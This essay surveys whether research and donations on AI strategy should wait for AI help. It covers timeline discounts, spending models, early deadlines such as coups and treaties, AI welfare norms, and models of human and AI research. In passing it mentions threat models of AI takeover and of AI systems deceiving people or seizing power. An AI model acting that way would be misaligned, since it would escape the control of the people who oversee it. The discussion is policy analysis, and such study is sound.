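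Cotton-Barratt doubts that 90% is much of a limit on confidence. He argues that if something like a technological singularity happens, there will be enormous progress in many directions, and some of the things people eventually want to do will be far harder than others. He doesn't assume that people will do every sensible thing as soon as it becomes possible, but some time later it becomes very easy, and he thinks it can then be more than 90% likely that somebody will have done it. Similarly, he says, people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would gain much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon.

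The analogy fits the division of galaxies well, since building an AI that can think about the problem should be far easier than sending anything to another galaxy. Coups are a poor fit, because seizing a government doesn't require technology much harder to build than a good AI adviser. Research capacity can also go unused. Humanity became vastly better at research before 1969, yet 80,000 Hours still counted fewer than five people working on space governance with the very long run in mind. Ord's 90% concerns analysis that someone has actually done on the issue, which is a stricter test than the one in the analogy.

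Cotton-Barratt suspected that he starts from a world where better strategic capacity arrives in good time and then considers departures from it, while Ord gives that world less special status. Cotton-Barratt thinks it deserves special status because current or near-term AI could power tools that improve strategic understanding, and people have obvious reasons to build them. (Earlier in 2026 he and several colleagues had published design sketches for such tools.) He wants to work out how to bet on this world properly, and then to commit only "a chunk of our portfolio" to it. Ord would also reduce the amount of late-stage work, so they disagree about how large the reduction should be.

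### Books, degrees and other slow projects

A career decision needs a second discount, for the chance that the work is finished too late. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues that nobody should plan around a single date for transformative AI. By this he roughly means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His own median is 2038, and he puts 80% of the probability between 3 and 100 years away. Even forecasters known for expecting AI soon have wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that it happens by then and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years.

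Ord gives the example of writing a book. After his last one, on existential risk, he thought there was no time to write another. A book takes about five years to have much effect, counting planning, writing, the publisher's schedule and a year or more for people to read it. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that transformative AI comes within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise expect. For someone who thinks the chance is 50%, it would keep half.

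That 80% covers only the risk of being late. If the book is about a question that AI has a 50% chance of answering anyway, and the two risks are independent, the book keeps about 40% of its value. Nearsightedness could reduce that further. Ord expects that if AI arrives in 2035, the world will look quite different from today's. Different companies may be leading, and China may have overtaken the United States in making chips. A book tied closely to the politics of 2026 would lose more of its value than one on general principles.

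But slow projects can have very large payoffs. In 2009 Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to give a share of their income to effective charities and now has more than 10,000 members. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time even after allowing for AI, because it is often several times better than the runner-up. He does not say how he got this figure, but the reasoning is the same as in his reply to the postponement argument. He also thinks that people who work on the AI transition may be actively betting on early AI, not just hedging against it.

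### Saving money to buy AI labour

Postponing looks more attractive for money than for work, because a donor who gives nothing this year still has the money, plus whatever it earned, while a researcher cannot get back a year spent doing nothing.

An earlier model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, supported spending slowly. Shorter timelines called for faster spending, but the best rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with an aggressive forecast. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, found that much higher rates were best. Their model has a single funder who divides money each year between safety research, influence over AI developers, and saving. Research and influence increase the world's preparedness, and the chance that AGI goes well rises along an S-shaped curve as preparedness grows. A computer then searches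 for the spending schedule that gives the best overall chance of AGI going well.

The best schedules in Cook and Corlouer's model spent between 5% and 35% of the fund a year, when actual spending was at most about 3%. The highest rate was for a median AGI date of 2030 and a hard safety problem. They chose their dates in 2022, so later forecasts should be compared with them by the number of years remaining. The 2030 case was 8 years off and had best rates of 25% to 35%, while the 2040 case was 18 years off and had best rates of roughly 8% to 18%. Ord's median of 2038 was 12 years off when he wrote, so it falls between the two.

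These figures depend on about 40 inputs, most of which are guesses. Cook, who made the estimates, reports spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". One input was the money available, which included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks after the estimates came out, which shows that saved money can be lost.

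The model is weak on postponement in particular. Cook and Corlouer expect its biggest weakness to be that it leaves out research by people the funder does not pay. This omission does no harm if there is little outside research, but if there is a great deal, the funder's own schedule hardly matters. They suggest approximating a large amount of outside research with a higher discount rate, which treats outside success as a risk that one's own work turns out useless, much as Ord does. In the model, a higher discount rate means spending sooner.

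They also let the funder keep some money for a "fire alarm", a final period in which everyone knows AGI is close. If the funder can spend 20% of the money in the last year, the result is 56% better than with no alarm. They suggest using this period to represent a late stage with very capable AI tools. Surprisingly, expecting an alarm also raised the best rate of spending before it.

MacAskill and Davidson make a much stronger case for waiting in Forethought's 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*. They argue that donors who take AI seriously could plausibly multiply their money 10 to 100 times by investing it, and that AI workers would remove the hiring bottleneck that makes it hard for organisations to grow quickly today. They conclude that donors should hold back most of what they plan to give until the intelligence explosion is under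 way, although they think the argument is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill's main worry is that good philanthropy may depend on learning from real projects one step at a time, which more AI labour could not speed up.

Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give away 5% of the budget before the end of 2029. Carol N would make it 30% to 50%. One reason is that most of the other future donors already hold AI shares. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of this year's funding. If everybody's investments grow tenfold, the same donor will later have $10 billion in a field that receives $1 trillion a year, which is 1%. (The reply first appeared on the blog of Manifund, and it half-jokingly suggests giving $100 million to Manifund's own grant programme.)

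Shares of the total are the right measure only if each year's problems are separate. If a question can wait, dollars spent in 2026 and 2031 add to the same body of research, and the 2031 dollar buys far more of it if AI labour is cheap by then. But a dollar saved until 2031 buys nothing for a question that governments have to settle in 2028. So MacAskill's argument is strongest for work that people should postpone anyway, and Carol N's is strongest for work that needs doing now. Both also approve of spending that prepares organisations to use large sums later. Carol N thinks most ordinary giving already does this, because new organisations need years to find out what works and to earn trust. A contributor to the discussion in *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* adds that donors will be wiser next year mainly because of what somebody funds this year.

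A comment under Carol N's reply quotes a harsher objection from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. He argues that by the time a donor sells, humanity will either have lost already or be winning and have plenty of money, so the extra funds will make little difference. Carol N thinks MacAskill disagrees because he sees a very wide range of possible futures even if humanity survives, which would leave a late donor with a lot to influence.

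*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and that many employees cannot sell or donate most of theirs until next spring. But *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable, and its value will fall if the share price does. A donor who turns down a project today, expecting this money to pay for it in 2028, should therefore apply Ord's discount here too, and count the project as funded only to the extent that the money is likely to reach it.

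## The case that some decisions come before the AI help does

Ord's discount depends on the chance that AI help arrives before anyone needs the answer. If a decision comes before that help on almost any forecast, the discount is very small. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that many important decisions come that early.

### The all-or-nothing view

The argument is a reply to sceptics who think only alignment needs work now, because a misaligned superintelligence would make every other problem irrelevant and an aligned one would solve them all.

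MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly set aside the case where superintelligence is misaligned and dispute the claim that an aligned one would make early preparation unnecessary. That claim holds only if the superintelligence arrives before the problem does, good solutions are still available by then, and the people who control it want the problem solved. A superintelligence aligned with a dictator, for example, would not restore parliament.

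MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is about preparation in general, which includes lobbying, training and building things as well as research. This explains much of the difference between them and Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar. The only things MacAskill and Moorhouse say can mostly wait are drug discovery, nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences, while Vaintrob and colleagues would postpone questions in nearly every area they discuss. But a deadline can be a good reason to act without being a reason to do more research, since people may already know well enough what to do. So for each kind of deadline, it matters whether research could still change the decision.

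### Seizing power with mid-level AI

Sometimes a problem arrives before AI can deal with it. During an intelligence explosion, a small group could use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. More capable AI would come later, but the group would control that too, so nobody else could use it to undo the coup.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes earlier than the danger of AI systems seizing power for themselves, because a takeover is surely easier for AI systems whose human partners already have a lot of power. If so, a coup could succeed with less capable AI, but it isn't necessarily likely at that stage, because somebody in the right position also has to attempt one. A research deadline should still be based on the earliest plausible date.

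They give public reasoning as another example, since AI may be able to disrupt it before AI can help govern the disruption. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in various conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. GPT-4 came out in 2023, when no AI could have designed good rules for political persuasion. But follow-up work suggests that the conversations worked mainly because the model cited relevant facts, so they are weak evidence that AI can talk people into falsehoods equally well. (MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's overall effect on reasoning to be positive.)

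One commenter on the 2026 paper by Vaintrob and colleagues worries that people who deal constantly with one dominant AI may drop whatever customs it treats as a threat, and that later AI might not be able to bring those customs back.

These early dangers justify some research. Nobody knows which safeguards against a coup will fail first, and a correct answer will be useless if it comes after a coup has succeeded. But the case is weaker for questions that already have a decent answer. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar proposed auditing for secret loyalties and buying from several suppliers in 2025. Another paper recommending the same things would add little. Somebody now has to make the audits work and get them into government contracts.

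### Precedents that governments are setting now

In other cases, the chance to influence a problem comes before the problem itself. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think these could affect how far countries build up drone armies later. They also expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant one, the Outer Space Treaty, had lasted nearly 60 years effectively unchanged, so they thought new rules might still apply during and after an intelligence explosion.

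The space forecast has not gone well so far. It rested on the *UNISPACE IV Non Paper by the Office for Outer Space Affairs*, in which the UN's space office argued for a big conference in 2027, when work on the sustainability of space activities, space resources and the Moon was due to converge. The three earlier conferences in the series met in 1968, 1982 and 1999.

In June 2026 the UN's committee on outer space failed to agree on holding the conference. Italy said the consultations had made promising progress but needed more time, according to the UN transcript. Martinez (2026) writes in *COPUOS at a turning point* that the committee could not even adopt its own report, which left it without an agreed agenda for 2027. The committee now has 110 members and makes every decision by consensus, and a UN cash shortage had cut the session by a day. Delegates also argued over the term "developing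 countries", which the United States now rejects.

Consensus among 110 members is hard to get even on minor points. If each member had a 1% chance of objecting to a clause, independently of the others, the clause would pass about a third of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse had hoped that a new treaty could include a clause requiring broad international agreement before anyone sends a mission beyond the Solar System. They thought it might pass without objection because hardly anyone in space law is paying attention to the subject. They may be right, but a single objection would block it.

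A United Nations working group is still drafting principles on space resources, and *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* records a plan for up to six extra meetings to reach consensus by 2027. The principles will not be binding, though Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, thinks they may well become the foundations of international law on the subject. Delegates had not agreed on all the wording in October 2025, when Space Renaissance International, an observer group, commented on it in *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). One proposed sentence would establish that extracting space resources is not inherently national appropriation, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids.

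This is the kind of precedent MacAskill and Moorhouse had in mind. If the first company to reach an asteroid may keep the metal, someone will eventually argue that whoever first reaches a star may keep it. So they were right that there would be something to influence around 2027, but probably wrong that it would be a major agreement.

The weapons example has held up better. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and a group of experts there has been working on a draft text. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules, so the talks may still produce a weak agreement or none.

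Governments could settle the rules on weapons within Vaintrob and colleagues' early period, so even by their test it is timely to ask what those rules should say about armies run largely by AI. A two-year study of the space principles that begins today will miss the deadline, and a short memo to a delegation would do more good. The question of how to divide up galaxies can still wait, because delegates won't ask about it.

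It is also unclear how much early rules will bind anyone later. The Outer Space Treaty is a single case, and it may have lasted partly because hardly anyone has been able to do the things it restricts. A rule that requires no sacrifice from a government in 2027 may not survive once breaking it is worth more than the country's whole economy.

### The dispute over AI welfare

AI welfare is the area where people disagree most about whether early norms will last. Vaintrob and colleagues would postpone questions such as exactly how companies should respond to what different AI systems report about themselves, or which kinds of software around a model would improve its welfare. They assume that AI systems whose interests matter morally will not exist in large numbers very soon. They would still study cheap precautions, when such systems might appear, which early decisions would be hard to reverse,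 and what the public is likely to eventually believe.

A commenter on the paper by Vaintrob and colleagues agreed that the specific questions it listed can wait, but thought other welfare work looked far better to do now. The commenter thought the best reason to do it was to avoid locking in bad norms or, more ambitiously, to set good ones that impose little burden. The commenter also expected the public to notice the subject soon, perhaps for misleading reasons, and thought people who join the discussion early could make it saner. This overlaps a good deal with the work Vaintrob and colleagues would keep. The commenter still expected to disagree with them, and the disagreement seems to be mainly about how much of the field's time the subject deserves.

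MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how bad norms could form without anyone choosing them. Customers want companions and imitations of real people, so companies will probably build systems that act as if they have feelings. Companies also have a reason to train systems to deny being sentient, reject the idea of digital rights, or prefer servitude, whatever the truth is. The authors compare this to how farmers bred broiler chickens for output, so that the chickens now grow about four times as fast as they did in the 1950s.

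This second pressure weakens the case for postponing all work on self-reports. If companies spend the next five years training their systems to deny having feelings, researchers in 2031 will have plenty of AI help but much worse evidence. Researchers may be able to wait to decide how to respond to self-reports, but they probably need to work out now how to train systems without making the reports less reliable.

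AI welfare is also where MacAskill and Moorhouse ask most directly for research. They think the most important work right now is to find out which rights for digital beings would be desirable, and under what conditions, because either granting or withholding rights could be a mistake. A right to own property and make contracts might give an AI system a peaceful alternative to deceiving people or seizing power, but it might also give the system enough legitimate power to make a takeover easier. Given this uncertainty, the early norms most worth setting are probably those that people could later withdraw, such as letting a system express a wish to leave its current situation, rather than voting rights, which would be much harder to take back.

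### Treaties, training and terms of office

Some preparation has to start years ahead because people are slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. It would be as if technology developed at its normal speed but everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

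They expect an intelligence explosion to produce roughly this tenfold speed-up, or more. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate would then have to stay relevant through fifty years' worth of technological change before anyone signed it. Superintelligent advisers could improve the drafts, but they would not necessarily make governments agree much faster. Anyone who wants a treaty in force early in an intelligence explosion therefore needs to know fairly soon what should be in it, which is a reason for research.

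Terms of office cause a similar delay. Whoever wins the American presidential election of November 2028 will normally serve until January 2033. If Vaintrob and colleagues' central guess is right, voters will choose that person more than two years before AI has greatly expanded humanity's capacity for strategy research. Company boards also need months or years to replace a chief executive. But this is mostly a reason for action rather than for more strategy research. MacAskill and Moorhouse want leaders who are cooperative, competent, emotionally stable and not after power for themselves. The reasons for wanting such leaders are clear without a new theory, and the hard part is getting them into office.

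Training is somewhere in between. If humans are still in charge after superintelligence arrives, their decisions will depend partly on what they already know, and they may not be able to catch up once events speed up. Most of this work is teaching, but someone also has to decide what a future minister should learn.

Machine learning researchers can influence AI companies by refusing to work for them, but most of this influence will disappear once AI has automated machine learning research. It may already be shrinking, since AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a "union of concerned computer scientists" that would boycott companies or governments that cross certain red lines. Members would have to agree on those red lines, but forming the union depends more on organisers than on further research.

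Another commenter on Vaintrob and colleagues' paper pointed out that strategy work is almost entirely thinking, which is why AI could speed it up so much. Other preparation needs physical inputs and has delays that thinking cannot remove. The commenter's example was biological monitoring and defences. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention several such measures, including stockpiles of protective equipment and far-UVC lamps that disinfect indoor air.

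Suppose a country needs two years to build factories for the lamps and three more to install them, and it wants protection by the end of 2031. It has to start now, so excellent AI advice in 2030 could improve only the last part of the installation. The commenter thought strategy researchers should try to foresee which preparations have lead times like this. They would have to do that research before the building starts.

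### Agreements before anyone knows who will win

Some agreements are possible only while the parties don't know who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reaches superintelligence first. Once one of them has won, it has no incentive to share.

They think both sides could accept this, because a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of controlling everything. Both options give an average share of 20%, so the preference for the guarantee comes entirely from attitudes to risk.

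Economists often describe these attitudes with an index of relative risk aversion, η (eta). The value of a share x is

u(x) = x^(1−η) / (1−η)

for any η except 1, where a logarithm takes its place. If η is 0, value is proportional to the share, and the two options are equally good. If η is 0.5, value grows with the square root of the share. Leaving out a constant factor, the guaranteed 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble is worth 0.2 × √1 = 0.2. Someone with this attitude would give up the gamble for a guaranteed share of just 4%.

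Most people have an index above 1, and American federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note elsewhere in the paper. At 1.4, the formula makes ending up with nothing infinitely bad. If the loser instead keeps 1% and the winner takes 99%, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 1.6%.

The same calculations show how the opportunity for a deal disappears. The table uses the milder index of 0.5 and assumes the winner takes everything if there is no deal.

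| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Left to bargain over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When one side is 95% likely to win, a deal is still possible, but that side would offer the other at most about a tenth. Such deals get steadily worse for the side that is behind, well before anyone has won.

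This argument assumes that both sides agree on the odds and that governments feel about power roughly as people feel about their own incomes. If each side believes it has a 75% chance of winning, each wants at least 56%, and no division can satisfy both. Most citizens probably would prefer a sure 20% to the gamble, but they won't be negotiating, and a leader who mainly wants to dominate a rival may see 20% as little better than nothing. Someone who thinks a thousand galaxies are exactly a thousand times as good as one has a risk-aversion index of zero and also has no reason to prefer the guarantee.

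The winner could also break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such commitments are very hard to make credible, but suggest that AI could help, for instance through systems that verifiably enforce a treaty. Those systems may not exist until it is fairly clear who is winning, which is too late. People would therefore have to work out how each side could check on the other with much less AI help. Of all the opportunities that will expire, this one gives the best reason for human research now, because neither government is likely to sign without a way to check on the other.

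The domestic version is easier. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. But as it becomes clearer who stands to gain from AI, those people will work harder to keep their advantage. The content of the agreement is fairly obvious, so the work needed now is mostly political.

### Putting off the decision until the advice exists

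People can sometimes postpone the decision too, until AI can help with it. A temporary ban on sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System would delay the decision about how to divide the stars.

Waiting to send probes to other galaxies would lose us very little. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, reaching most of the available galaxies would take up to 30 billion years even at 99% of the speed of light, so a ten-year delay adds about one part in three billion to the longest trips. Cheating is a bigger problem. Governments would have to stop a cheater's probe before launch, because a ship sent later could hardly catch it at that speed. For now a launch would be hard to hide, since getting one kilogram to 99% of the speed of light takes about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, roughly a thousandth of the energy humanity uses in a year. A launch would be easier to hide in a much larger economy, and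 slower probes need far less energy.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that restrictions in space would be easier to accept if they took effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Someone would still have to define the trigger and decide who may lift the restrictions. If lifting them required the consent of all 110 members of the UN's space committee, they might never end. The restrictions would therefore replace one enormous research question with a few small ones that need early answers, which Vaintrob and colleagues should welcome.

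Some decisions can't wait for AI help. Conspirators could attempt a coup before better advice is available, and companies are already running the AI systems whose welfare is in question.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider slowing the intelligence explosion as a whole. A large lead could allow a country to slow down during the fastest period, and governments could require safety tests before companies release new systems. They also suggest starting the explosion sooner so that it spreads over a longer time, though this would leave less time to prepare beforehand.

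A general slowdown gives people more time, but it doesn't necessarily change the order of events. Suppose good AI advice arrives 40% of the way through the explosion and a dangerous decision comes at 60%. People would have about ten weeks to use the advice in a one-year explosion, and a year in a five-year one. But if the decision comes at 40% and the advice at 60%, the advice still arrives too late when everything slows down equally. To get it in time, people would have to delay that particular decision or bring the advice forward.

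## The case that early findings make later AI research more productive

Most of the calculations so far treat human and AI research as contributions to a single total. If that is right, a finding from 2026 becomes a tiny part of the total once AI systems have done thousands of researcher-years of work on the same question. But researchers also build on earlier findings, and a finding that points AI systems in a good direction could be worth more when more of them can use it.

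### Research that people cannot finish

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that some lines of alignment research that would take people decades may be worth pursuing even if very capable AI is only a few years away, because AI systems could take them over and finish them. The better people understand a line of research, the better they can direct an AI system to pursue it. Even a very incomplete research agenda can go into a prompt, and without one people have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study.

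Nesov mainly has in mind agent foundations, the theoretical study of what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason. The argument matters less for work that could be useful soon anyway, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and AI control, the search for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.

Ord also defended some long-term work, but for a different reason. He calculated that work on a late-stage question keeps its value mainly if AI help fails to arrive. Nesov expects the work to be useful if the help does arrive, and says the argument doesn't depend on a significant chance that AI comes late.

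In the replies to Nesov, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that AI systems will have to actually pursue the direction, which probably requires the leaders of an AI company to respect it. Jurkovic therefore thinks researchers should work on their credibility now and leave engineering-heavy projects until engineering is cheap. *You should delay engineering-heavy research* gives the same advice about engineering, and compares such projects to a probe launched towards Alpha Centauri in 2025, which would probably arrive after one launched in 2040. John Wentworth doubted that company leaders matter so much, since outsiders can use public models on their own agendas. He would rather researchers learn to use AI researchers well.

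Another reader, Charbel-Raphaël, accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but thought short timelines still make such work about 10 times less useful. It also takes time away from policy and from the safety of existing systems. Charbel-Raphaël suspected motivated reasoning too, because people who have spent years on theory would like to hear that it still matters. The factor of 10 is a guess, but it is much smaller than the hundredfold loss in the simplest case for postponing.

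### Adding and multiplying

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) clarifies what the two sides disagree about. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter who does it. In the multiplicative model, people manage a great many AI graduate students. Progress is limited by how well they can direct and judge the students' work, so what they learn today makes all the later AI labour more productive. Gietelink Oldenziel suggests that a unit of expertise built now could be worth ten times as much output later.

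Write H for the amount of human work on a question and L for the amount of AI work, and assume as before that the benefit grows with the logarithm of what they produce together. If they add, the benefit is log(H + L), and one more unit of human work is worth

1/(H + L)

If they multiply, the benefit is log(H × L), which is the same as log H + log L. One more unit of human work is then worth

1/H

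whatever L is. With 10 units of human work and 1,000 of AI work, the next human unit is worth about 0.001 in the additive model and 0.1 in the multiplicative one. This also changes Ord's discount. A 90% chance of AI help left 11% of the value of present work, but only because the human and AI work added up. If they multiply, all of the value is left.

Economists have a formula that includes both models and everything in between, the constant-elasticity function. With equal weights on human and AI work, output is

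Y = (½H^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0 the formula turns into √(H × L), which is a version of the multiplicative model. When ρ is negative they are strong complements, so a shortage of either one holds back the whole project. If the benefit is log Y, one more unit of human work is worth

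H^(ρ−1) / (H^ρ + L^ρ)

The table sets H to 1 and raises AI work from 1 to 100.

| Exponent ρ | Value of the next human unit when L = 1 | When L = 100 | Output when L = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 30.3 |
| 0 (multiplicative) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| −1 (strong complements) | 0.5 | 0.99 | 2 |

(The multiplicative value is 0.5 here and not 1 because the equal weights put a square root on H.)

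With strong complements, human work becomes almost twice as valuable, but the last column shows that a hundredfold increase in AI labour only doubles output. Someone who expects strong complements should therefore also expect AI to be a disappointing strategy researcher. In the multiplicative case, AI can increase output tenfold without making human work any less valuable.

If the multiplicative model is only roughly right, human work could still lose most of its value. In the row for an exponent of 0.5, it has lost more than 80% of its value by L = 100 and 98% by L = 10,000. For any exponent above zero, the value eventually falls towards zero as AI labour grows.

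### What decides which model fits

Early findings complement later AI research if that research depends on something only people can supply, such as a well-chosen question or a reliable judgement of the answer. If AI systems could reach the same findings on their own, with few resources and before anyone needs them, then the early findings are substitutes for later AI research.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, names three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Suppose AI does 90% of a project's work 100 times as fast, while people do the other 10% at their old speed. If the tasks are done one after another, the project takes 0.1 + 0.009, or about 11%, of its original time. People's work takes up nearly all of that time, so an idea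 that halves the time they need almost doubles the speed of the project. But if AI learns to do their part too, the same idea is worth very little.

Most people expect judgement to be the part of research that stays human longest. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in *AI in Science*, treat human judgement as indispensable for coming up with explanations, understanding context and weighing trade-offs, particularly where data are sparse. Strategy research is that kind of work. Fourie, in *AI and the Research Team*, expects AI to automate codifiable tasks first, and counts mathematics among the most codifiable fields.

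One commenter replied to Gietelink Oldenziel that they could get value from a language model only when asking about something they almost knew already, because it usually gave a series of convincing wrong answers before a right one. Another commenter doubted that human supervision would be the bottleneck for very long, and thought better general methods for overseeing AI would help more with any given problem than becoming an expert on it.

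### Why the human work has to come early

Even if human and AI work multiply, people might be able to supply the human part later. Suppose they put 50 researcher-years into a question before AI does most of the research, and another 10 during the year when it does. In the multiplicative model, an extra researcher-year of early work is then worth 1/60. But if the question becomes urgent and attracts 600 researcher-years during that year instead of 10, the extra early work is worth only 1/650, about nine-tenths less. Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar expect human attention to grow along with AI help, so such a surge could easily happen.

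Early work is most valuable if human effort will be scarce later or if the subject takes years to learn. Its value also depends on whether the results are written down or held by experts, because a written finding can be given to every AI system at once, while an expert can supervise only a limited number of systems and may have left the field by then. When one reader asked whether current research is mainly a way to train researchers, Gietelink Oldenziel answered that both the training and the knowledge seemed significant.

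Another reason to start early is serial depth, which Ord included in his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. Some work has stages that must be done in order. A builder can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before finishing the ninth, however many workers are available. If a risk calls for a lot of deep and novel research, that research may also have to be done in stages, so people should begin before the problem is close.

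Ord was less certain of this than of anything else in the essay. He didn't know how many years ahead the research would have to start, and the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most.

The case for an early start is weaker if AI speeds up each stage of the research. Suppose a question has 20 stages that must be done in order, and each takes a research group three months. People would need five years, however many groups they had, while AI systems that think ten times as fast would need six months. If people finished the first eight stages over two years, they would save the AI systems less than two and a half months. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the related point that limits on parallel work could slow automated research, but AI systems could also get better at choosing what to try, and do so much faster than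 people.

Some stages of research take time that faster thinking can't shorten. One of Nesov's readers mentioned research on ageing, much of which involves collecting data on slow processes. A study that starts in 2031 cannot have five years of data in 2032. For AI welfare, a yearly record of how models describe themselves might be similar, unless companies keep the old models. Serial depth is a good reason to start such work now, but a weaker reason to start on pure theory, unless AI turns out to be slow at theory too.

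### New concepts

Vaintrob and colleagues suggest in *Which questions can't we punt?* that AI may be able to automate strategy research within a fixed ontology (a given set of basic concepts) before it is good at devising new concepts. People who develop better concepts now would then keep contributing for longer, because all later AI labour would use those concepts.

Voting rights for AI systems show why this could matter. An AI researcher could write hundreds of competent papers on how to give each AI system one vote without noticing that "each AI system" may not refer to anything definite. A thousand copies that share their memories might be one voter, a thousand voters or something the law has no word for. Vaintrob and colleagues want people to ask which AI systems are like entities and which are like tools, and how to think about a system made up of people and AI together. They also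 ask whether the standard dangers (AI takeovers, catastrophic misuse and coups) are the main ones or just the easiest to describe.

They make one exception to their advice on postponing, for the question of how beings of vastly different sizes and abilities could live together well. This question may not matter until late in the AI transition, but they think answering it could require new theory and a lot of serial time, so people may need to begin now.

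Conceptual work is slow and hard to evaluate. Vaintrob and colleagues admit that work on some foundational questions may take too long to inform decisions in the next few years. People usually recognize a useless experiment eventually, but a bad concept can attract followers for decades. Charbel-Raphaël worried that AI systems that start from flawed human theories might entrench them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how reliable the guidance has to be. Suppose there are ten research directions, only one of which is right, and AI systems would otherwise divide their effort evenly. An influential human paper leads them to put half their effort into one direction and spread the rest over all ten. If the paper is correct, the right direction gets 55% of the effort instead of 10%. If it is wrong, the right direction gets 5%. With logarithmic returns, the gain is log 5.5, or about 1.7,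 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.7. The paper therefore helps on average only if it has at least a 29% chance of being correct, about three times the 10% chance of picking the right direction at random. AI systems that can spot a bad direction quickly will lose less from a wrong paper, but they also have less need of a correct one.

The most promising conceptual work probably turns a vague question into one that AI can make progress on. A commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's piece included this in a list of things to do before AI takes over most research, suggesting that people find problems that are hard to speed up today but could become easy to speed up with a few years of effort. The commenter's example was the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

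### What AI built on in mathematics

Mathematics in 2026 is the best available test of these models, because AI labour increased so suddenly.

One of the most famous problems about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the successful method to a 2021 doctoral thesis by Luis Martínez-Zoroa. While most of the field used computer simulations, he developed techniques that needed no computer. By 2023 he and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, had proved that a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up. But their proof needed a messy outside force, whereas the prize problem required a smooth one.

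The mathematician Terence Tao explained in a September post that their method keeps adding small, fast ripples to a flow, and the slower parts of the flow amplify the ripples exponentially (Tao, 2026). In August 2026 Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with a great deal of AI help, extended the method to a smooth force for the Euler equations. They had the proof checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step. On 7 September, Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that the same result for Navier–Stokes looked very feasible in the near future, and OpenAI announced that result the next day.

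According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. About 100 AI agents first proved a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems, and a group of about 10,000 had the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first launch. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers.

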